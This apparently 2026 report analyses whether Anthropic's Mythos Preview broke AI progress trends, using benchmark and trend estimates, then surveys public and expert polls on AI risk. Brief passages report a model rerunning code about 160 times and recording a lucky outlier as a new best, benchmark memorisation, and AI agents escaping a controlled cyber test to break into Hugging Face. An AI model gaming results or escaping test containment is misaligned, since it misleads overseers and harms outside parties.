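Anthropic calculated the slope ratio to help check whether its models had crossed a threshold in its policy. The threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. The company used to rule this out by showing that its models failed certain research tasks, but Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, did better than top human performers on all of them. Anthropic then started measuring the overall pace of progress, because AI could not be speeding up progress if the pace had not increased. It found an upward bend in the trend and had to explain why it did not think AI was responsible.

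Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the advances it could identify. They said they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic gave outside reviewers some further detail but kept the advances secret, so everyone else has to take this account on trust.

Anthropic also argued that the slope leading up to Mythos Preview could only reflect the work that went into building it. If AI had caused the bend, older models would have been responsible, and the effect of Mythos Preview on research would show up only in later models. This is a good reason to think Mythos Preview didn't cause the bend, but it doesn't show that older models didn't contribute.

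Another argument was that making researchers more productive doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But they also need computing power to try out their ideas, and the model didn't give them any more of it. Anthropic calculated that AI would have to make its staff roughly ten times more productive again, or about forty times in all, before overall progress doubled. A simple formula shows how much depends on this calculation:

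speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^e

If a fortyfold gain in productivity doubles the pace of progress, then e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. Anthropic described its figures for this relationship as best estimates, and a survey of how productive people feel is also imprecise.

Anthropic looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. Anthropic admitted that it had investigated only claims of success, which may have biased the result.

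Only the interviews directly address what caused the bend, and outsiders can't check them. The arguments about productivity and early claims concern what Mythos Preview could do, which matters for the next bend, not this one. Still, there was other evidence that the model couldn't replace researchers. It once ran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as a new best. Only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Outside testers found that it worked out four of the five key insights from an unpublished research project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but that it was overconfident and tested its ideas too little. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

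### How many months ahead

Two outside analyses used public data to estimate how early Mythos Preview arrived. *How good is Mythos?*, published in May by the newsletter Point Estimate, found it at most slightly ahead of trend. In June, Epoch AI found it far ahead of trend in cybersecurity.

| Estimate by | Ability and models compared | Months ahead | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General ability, Anthropic's models only | About 5 | Large error bars |
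| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, all companies | 1 to 2 | −1 to 4.5 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity, all companies | 0.75 | 2.6 at the 90th percentile |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, all companies | 7 | 3 to 13 (90% interval) |

The two estimates for cybersecurity look incompatible. They also differ on which model was stronger. Point Estimate put GPT-5.5 at 1.4 months ahead of trend, slightly further than Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI put it at 3 months ahead, less than half as far as Mythos Preview.

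Part of the explanation is that Mythos Preview had two versions. The UK's AI Security Institute and others first tested an early version, and Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so people who called the two models equal were right about the version they had seen. The two versions differed on the institute's harder simulated attack, which no model had completed when Point Estimate made its calculation. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model still scored zero.

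The tests available in May were also too easy. Point Estimate's best evidence against a large jump came from the CyberGym benchmark, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is practically saturated, because some of its 1,507 tasks are too badly described for any model to solve as intended. If the highest achievable score is about 85%, such a small gap may hide a large difference in skill. Harder tests soon appeared and showed clear differences between the models. One was ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports an average of 9.9 points for Mythos Preview, 5.5 for Opus 4.8 and 3.7 for Opus 4.7.

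The two analyses also combined their tests differently. Point Estimate took the median of how far ahead of trend the model was on each test, which ignores how large the biggest gaps are. If a model is 0, 0.5, 0.75, 6 and 12 months ahead on five tests, the median is 0.75 months and the mean is almost 4. Epoch AI fitted about fifteen tests together on a single scale, where very large gains on a few hard tests can raise the overall score. A median protects against one freak result, but it works badly if most of the tests are too easy to show a difference.

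Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to how much more capable the April version was, because it is based on tests of that version and includes harder ones. But it mainly measures the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It measures much less of the ability to find flaws, for which there were no good unsaturated tests.

The rise in recorded software flaws is large but hard to interpret. In April, 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview recorded about 2.4 times as many serious flaws in their software as their average for 2025, and in May about 3.6 times as many. But they were also searching much harder than before, because Project Glasswing had given them up to $100 million in free use of the model. Epoch AI cites evidence that older and smaller models could already recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. It concluded that Mythos Preview was probably better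 at finding flaws because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. This could greatly help a company whose staff have to check every report by hand.

The estimates of general ability differ mainly because they use different trend lines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, and a company that is behind its competitors on some skill can improve sharply on its own record just by catching up. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, far above any earlier Anthropic model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95% in March. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* still treats a comparison within one company as the right one. It is right for finding out whether something had changed inside Anthropic, for example because AI was helping with research, but a claim that AI in general had jumped needs a comparison with the best models from every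 company.

Point Estimate made that comparison by running Epoch AI's public code on Mythos Preview's published scores. The model scored about 160.4 on the ordinary ECI, one month ahead of trend. When Point Estimate replaced one flawed programming benchmark with a better one and added a few others, the score rose to 161.5, two months ahead. Converting Anthropic's private scores to the public scale gave a result in between.

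Even a two-month lead may come from the choice of dates. Most models on these charts are dated by their public release, but Mythos Preview is dated by its announcement. If it were dated to June, when Claude Fable 5 became the first model of its class open to the public, every estimate in the table would fall by two months. The lead in general ability over the whole industry would then disappear, Anthropic's lead over its own trend would be about three months, and Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity would be about five. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, and using that date would add six weeks to each of the table's estimates.

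Some of Mythos Preview's apparent progress in programming may have come from memorising solutions. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of the trend on that test. OpenAI had examined some of the test's 500 problems in February and found that at least 82 were faulty, mostly because their automatic checks rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than 60% of the faulty problems, which is hard to explain unless it had seen some of the solutions in training. Anthropic maintains that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement.

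Memorisation may also have affected SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that Point Estimate used. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend there, its best result on any benchmark that Point Estimate rates as high quality. But Anthropic's check found a higher typical probability of memorisation for the model's answers on SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for those on SWE-bench Verified (35%). Leaving out SWE-bench Pro would lower Point Estimate's higher ECI estimate by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress.

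By these estimates, Mythos Preview is a large advance in one dangerous skill and a small one in general ability. Even the top of Epoch AI's range, 13 months, is less than the two or three years that might count as a discontinuity in such a fast-moving field, and far less than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Mythos Preview crossed a threshold when it became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack. Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 in its best attempt, so Mythos Preview needed only four more. Epoch AI expects that if such a model were widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

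### What the later models showed

By the summer there were enough new models to test whether Mythos Preview had started a faster trend. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May and scored it on a smaller set of tests. It got 155.5 points, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Like Opus 4.7, it was on the old trend line.

Mythos 5, which followed on 9 June, was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. If the faster pace had continued, that gap should have widened. Anthropic concluded that its models were still improving at a roughly constant rate.

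In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1 points, which made it the first Opus model above the old trend. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the same scale. The old trend predicts a gain of 1.7 points over the 45 days between the two releases, and the two faster slopes that Anthropic published in April predict gains of 3.6 and 8.3. The measured gain was 0.8, with a margin of error of 4 or 5 points on each score. The steepest slope therefore looks wrong, but the data can't distinguish the old trend from the more moderate of the two April slopes. Anthropic did not interpret Opus 5 as a further change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

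So far, Mythos Preview looks more like a jump equal to about five months of Anthropic's own progress than the start of a lasting acceleration. Opus 5 reached the same level three and a half months later, which suggests that the advantage of a larger model didn't last long.

The industry as a whole followed a similar path. In September OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167 on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score had risen 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since September 2024 was 14 points a year, and an earlier estimate was 15. Measured from GPT-5, Astra was three to seven weeks ahead of those rates, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. If Point Estimate was right about Mythos Preview, the best score rose by 13 to 16 points a year from April to September. The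 faster pace that began in 2024 continued, with no clear sign of a second speed-up.

METR's measurements could no longer help settle whether the models of 2026 broke the trend. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

Cybersecurity was the main exception to steady progress. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models were above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. This supports Epoch AI's estimate but isn't fully independent confirmation, because Epoch AI's cyber index includes some of the institute's results. An average over many skills can hide a jump in one of them. The average pace of progress was ordinary, but OpenAI's agents still broke into the AI company Hugging Face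 during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

### One model, two scores

The most striking rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules players must work out for themselves. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best AI model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

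The two scores differ because the foundation ran the same model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that presents each task, carries out the model's moves and decides how much of the earlier play remains available to it. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI had designed to manage what information remains available to the model. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation treated 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

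Both results are real. The higher one shows what Astra can do with the best available software, and the lower one is the fairer comparison with Opus 5. Comparing Opus 5's 30% with Astra's 99.9% mixes an improvement in the model with a change in the software around it, which exaggerates how much the models improved in six weeks.

Ordinary progress in general ability could account for even the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, without a break in the trend. Opus 4.6 has 155.2 points on the ECI and Astra has 167. If ARC-AGI-3 scores follow the usual S-shaped curve, the benchmark is steep enough that a model needs only about 6 more ECI points to go from 5% to 50%, which takes about five months at 14 points a year. This is a rough calculation from two models, and the test is too new to have a trend of its own.

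## What the public feared in 2025 and 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, most Americans were already uneasy about AI, mainly because of jobs, fraud and false information. In one very large survey that winter, a rogue AI had ranked last among their worries. By the end of September, nearly three in four Americans in another poll said they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. The two polls asked very different questions, so the gap between their results may not reflect a dramatic change in opinion.

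### Jobs, fraud and misinformation

YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) asked them to flag which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally, then to rate how worried they were on a five-point scale. Everyone above the lowest point counted as worried, including people who were only "somewhat worried".

Job loss was the most common fear among Americans, at 64%, and ranked first in every state. Next came "cognitive dependency", or becoming unable to think for oneself (56%), and misinformation (52%). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all worried more people than AI "going rogue". The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 27% feared a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the lowest share on the list and a low one for a measure that counted mild worry.

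Between December 2025 and February 2026, the polling firm JL Partners asked more than 3,000 Americans for their top three concerns about AI. According to *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), an online news article, the most common concern was falling for AI-enabled fraud, chosen by 37%, while 32% chose inaccurate answers from chatbots and 28% chose surveillance. The article doesn't mention extinction and gives no figure for job loss, which JL Partners may not have offered as an option. The poll is reasonable evidence that fraud worried more people than damage to education (19%) or political bias (18%), but not that it was Americans' greatest fear about AI.

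People who rated each risk separately also put deception near the top. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that participants in the October 2025 study worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and much less about the other risks, which they rated similarly.

The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025, according to FOX 5 New York's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*. Victims made 22,364 complaints and lost $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from cyber-enabled crime, but the true share may be higher because victims can't always tell whether a voice or document was made with AI. Gallup found that 98% of American adults consider scams a threat, so some of the fear of AI fraud is probably fear of fraud in general.

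Many Americans expected large-scale harm from hostile governments using AI. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, 77% worried about US rivals using AI to cause political chaos, and 71% worried about permanent job losses (Government Technology, *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*). In a Gallup poll covered by Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

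These pollsters all suggested specific dangers to respondents. By contrast, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 10,000 people between April and August 2025, let Americans explain in their own words why they thought AI was unsafe. The main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Extinction was not among them, although "too little control" could mean anything from weak privacy laws to a machine that nobody can switch off.

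Many people also thought AI was moving surprisingly fast before they heard of Mythos Preview. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. Of these, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said it was developing more slowly. The poll measured people's surprise and did not test whether AI progress had departed from its trend.

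People more familiar with AI were less concerned in one survey and more concerned in another. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never used it. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Using AI may reduce concern and reading about it may increase it, but neither survey can show cause and effect.

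### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, and neither company knew at first. Anthropic then disclosed similar breaches by its own models. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger AI posed to humanity, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Several pollsters surveyed Americans that month, while the warnings were still in the news.

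Politico's pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. About half thought AI leaders who warned of such an outcome were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

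Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September under the same title as the March poll, found greater concern, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Could potentially" is a very weak claim, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can still be concerned about it. Politico's question was more demanding because people had to say how large the risk was.

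The percentages who gave the strongest answers to the two questions are much closer. In Politico's poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and in Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a little over a third of Americans took the danger very seriously under either wording.

Two other September polls were about harm more generally. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. "Serious harm" could mean mass unemployment or widespread fraud as easily as extinction, so this 73%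 and Quinnipiac's 73% measure different things. Most respondents knew about the warnings, since 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

Americans' support for a pause depended heavily on what other options a poll offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down.

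The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published their poll in October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. The first figure may be high mainly because of the wording, since hardly anyone would call human control unimportant. It is still notable that respondents rated protecting workers almost as highly only weeks after the warnings. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told AP reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then mentioned *The Terminator*.

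The 64% in October doesn't show a rise from March. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI in March, and 57% said it was too fast, but 15% chose "not sure". Without them, the March figure is 57 / (57 + 26 + 2), or 67%, slightly more than in October. The two pollsters also reached people in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show a fall either.

### What changed on the same questions

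The longest series of answers to a repeated question comes from Pew Research Center. It has asked Americans since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

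| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and then the extinction warnings were in the news. The total has since stayed within two points. Pew Research Center reports that the latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, with 3,488 people and a margin of error of 1.8 points. It came more than two months after Mythos Preview was announced and shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face.

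Overall concern stayed flat from 2023 to 2026 as two large changes nearly cancelled out: it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Samples of a single age group are smaller, but chance is unlikely to explain changes of that size. Worry about jobs is a more likely reason for the rise among the young than fear of extinction, since extinction would threaten every age group. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

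Older groups became more pessimistic about jobs as well, and three pollsters found the same trend in the population as a whole:

| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| Gallup, over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, no period given | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

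Gallup asked about harm in general and found a different pattern from Pew's. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2026 increase brought the share back to about its 2023 level, though comparing only 2025 and 2026 would hide this. Most people, 52%, thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

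Quinnipiac came closest to tracking opinion across the whole period by asking whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then was 53% in September. The large increase therefore came before Mythos Preview, the break-in and the September warnings. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the later two-point fall could easily be due to chance.

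The best evidence on the effect of Mythos Preview alone comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −7.2 to +2.4 points, so the data are consistent with no change, a fair-sized fall or a small rise. Comparing each person's two answers gave an average fall of 1.4 points, which was also not statistically significant.

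A model that specialists argued about for months seems to have made little impression on the public. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first Annenberg survey and 76% in the second. Two weeks after the announcement, voters were still thinking about more familiar problems. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

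The Annenberg surveys ended too early to measure the reaction to the break-in. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share of respondents who said it is rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The margin of error is 3 points, so a change of that size between two polls could easily be chance.

These general questions can't show which danger people had in mind. Someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good because of jobs would give the same answer after starting to worry about extinction. The results make it unlikely that the events of 2026 turned many more people against AI, but they don't show whether people who already disliked it found another reason to.

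### Human misuse or autonomous agents

In September, Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% said AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing such harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. The poll came two months after a group of AI agents had broken into a real company, so it might seem to show that the public had hardly noticed the incidents.

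Quinnipiac had no earlier result to compare with the 33% who feared autonomous agents more than human misuse, so that share could have been 15% in the spring, or 40%. Many of the 52% who feared human misuse more must also have been worried about agents, since 73% of the same sample were concerned about human survival. People who feared agents more could account for at most 33 of those 73 points, so at least 40 or so must have come from people who feared misuse more or had no view.

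The 52% result shows that people worry more about who controls AI than about AI that nobody controls, as Anthropic's survey had found the year before. It doesn't show whether they worry more about older fears such as fraud or about catastrophe. Both options mention harm to humanity, which suggests something much larger than a cloned voice on the telephone. The option about human misuse also covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and a government that uses it to spy on everyone.

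### Concern outside the United States

Loss of control also worried people in other countries before the summer of 2026. In June GZERO Media (2026) reported on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". They answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident can't have caused their answers.

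Attitudes toward AI varied far more between countries than the available technology did. The United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. People in all these countries could read about the same models, so the differences should have been smaller if new capabilities alone determined how much people feared AI. GZERO Media links optimism in poorer countries to hopes of economic growth, and pessimism in rich ones to worries about white-collar and entry-level jobs.

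A year earlier AI had seemed a much less pressing problem. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, though 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The difference between the two surveys may not reflect a rise in concern, because they covered different countries and the later one asked about the next five years, which favours a technology that people expect to grow.

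### Three readings of the apparent shift

The repeated questions show no sign that older worries shrank, as they should have if fear had moved from fraud and fakes to large-scale harm. Fear of job losses rose on all three, and people still considered protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under control. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe left concern about present harms unchanged, which is also evidence against such a shift. But none of the repeated questions covered fraud or deepfakes, so concern about those could have fallen a little without anyone noticing.

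People may instead have added large-scale harm to the worries they already had. The difference between 27% in Anthropic's late 2025 survey and 73% in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll is almost no evidence of this, because the questions were so different. Anthropic's respondents had to select the destruction of civilisation by a rogue AI from a list of 20 harms as a personal worry. Quinnipiac asked about a single danger, described it in the mildest terms and didn't say whether the AI would be acting on its own.

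Comparing similarly mild questions suggests a much smaller change. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed polls up to the autumn of 2025, put concern about loss of control at around 60% and found no strong evidence that fear of existential risk was growing. Politico's 63% is about 2 points above the May 2023 figure, and Quinnipiac's 73% is about 12 points above it. The real increase could be anywhere in that range, or a little outside it, because the questions all differed.

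The third reading is that pollsters had begun to ask new questions. Quinnipiac's March release covered jobs, health care, military targeting, data centres, political advertisements and faked videos, but not human survival, which was in the September headline. Even Annenberg's list of 13 areas that AI might affect, from household bills to children's safety, did not include a catastrophe. Newspaper readers in the autumn of 2026 would have seen more polls with alarming percentages than before, and could easily have taken them as evidence of a new fear.

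This third reading probably explains most of the apparent shift, but not all of it. Pollsters asked about survival because it was in the news, and their respondents had followed the news too. Some people in Public First's survey described AI taking control before the September polls asked about it. Some widening of fear therefore seems likely, though nobody can say how much. The idea that fear moved has the least support. Asking Quinnipiac's survival question again would help a good deal, especially in a month when no AI company was warning of disaster.

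### Why extinction warnings mobilise few people

People may not act on what they tell pollsters about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, tested which of 18 short messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

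The 1,063 American participants each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each participant saw each message about three times, alongside different ones. A message has a positive score if participants picked it as most compelling more often than least compelling, and a score of zero means the two happened about equally often.

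Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, and existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the paper's results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The messages about weapons of mass destruction were also about large-scale harm. Judging by their score, people seem to respond better to a catastrophe with a familiar weapon and a human culprit than to one caused by AI alone, which is consistent with Quinnipiac's forced choice. This may be more because people find it hard to picture AI alone causing mass death than because they can't face the idea of mass death.

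Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war. They accept that it affected public opinion and policy even though nuclear war was also an existential threat. They respond that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and that millions of viewers remembered the bombing of others. By the same reasoning, a real AI disaster could make extinction warnings far more effective. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real event, but it was far less destructive than the bombing of Hiroshima, so it probably does much less to make those warnings persuasive.

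The experiment only compared messages with one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would move to act. Participants said which messages they found compelling, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, and better writing might have raised the average for existential risk. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

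The 2026 Annenberg surveys nonetheless offer some support for the view that people respond to what is close to them. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and it rose just as much among people who took part in both surveys. Answers to the other questions in the comparison did not change significantly. When Quinnipiac had asked opponents in March about three possible reasons for their view, electricity costs mattered to 72% of them, water use to 64% and noise to 41%.

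## What experts feared and failed to foresee in 2025 and 2026

American AI experts were much less worried than the public about most effects of AI on daily life, but they were similarly worried about false information. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. They recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences on subjects ranging from technical research to business and ethics. Because nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI, they could not adjust the experts' answers to match the whole profession, so the results describe only the experts who replied.

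McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, give the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned about particular risks:

| Extremely or very concerned about | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
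| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

About two-thirds of the experts were also highly concerned about people using AI to impersonate others, and the public was more worried still.

Experts and the public disagreed partly about which jobs were at risk. Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years (39% versus 64%), but more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% versus 33%).

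Experts may be calmer because they know the technology better. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. It may also matter that they earn their living from AI, since 76% expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Their employer seems to make a difference too. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

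None of the specific risks in this comparison was extinction or loss of control, so it can't show which group feared those more.

### What researchers told AI Impacts

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction in its fourth survey in a series begun in 2016. It did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

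Respondents' median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which could be due to chance. The median can double with little change of opinion because people tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already given 10% or more, so another 3% would be enough to double the median. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

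Researchers also expected powerful machines sooner. They saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, rather than by 2047 as they had previously forecast. In 2016, the forecast had been 2061. The expected wait had fallen by 27 years since then, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from changes in the forecast. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2098. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for it.

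The scenarios that worried most researchers were the same as those Grace and colleagues had found a year earlier. The table gives the share who thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern:

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Engineered viruses, authoritarian control, growing inequality | 71% to 73% | 69% to 72% |

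In a 2024 survey, 46% of researchers worried about powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43% worried about AI causing a catastrophe. At the end of that year, faked media was still the most common worry among specialists, ahead of loss of control. The respondents answered before DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Mythos Preview came out, so the survey can't show whether those models changed their minds.

Portfolio also describes a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk. This suggests that extinction seldom comes to researchers' minds unless someone asks about it, as Civiqs found with the public. The result is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still think more often about something else.

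### What a failed forecast shows

People who say that AI progress surprised them may misremember what they used to expect. A forecast written down beforehand is better evidence. If a forecaster gave an outcome a probability p and it then happened, their surprise can be measured as:

surprise in bits = −log₂(p)

An outcome to which they gave 50% is worth one bit of surprise, and one to which they gave 25% is worth two.

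In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on general questions. According to its later review, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. An AI did win gold, which amounted to 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists. Christiano's 8% forecast was about as far off as the specialists', and Yudkowsky's 16% was somewhat closer, at 2.6 bits.

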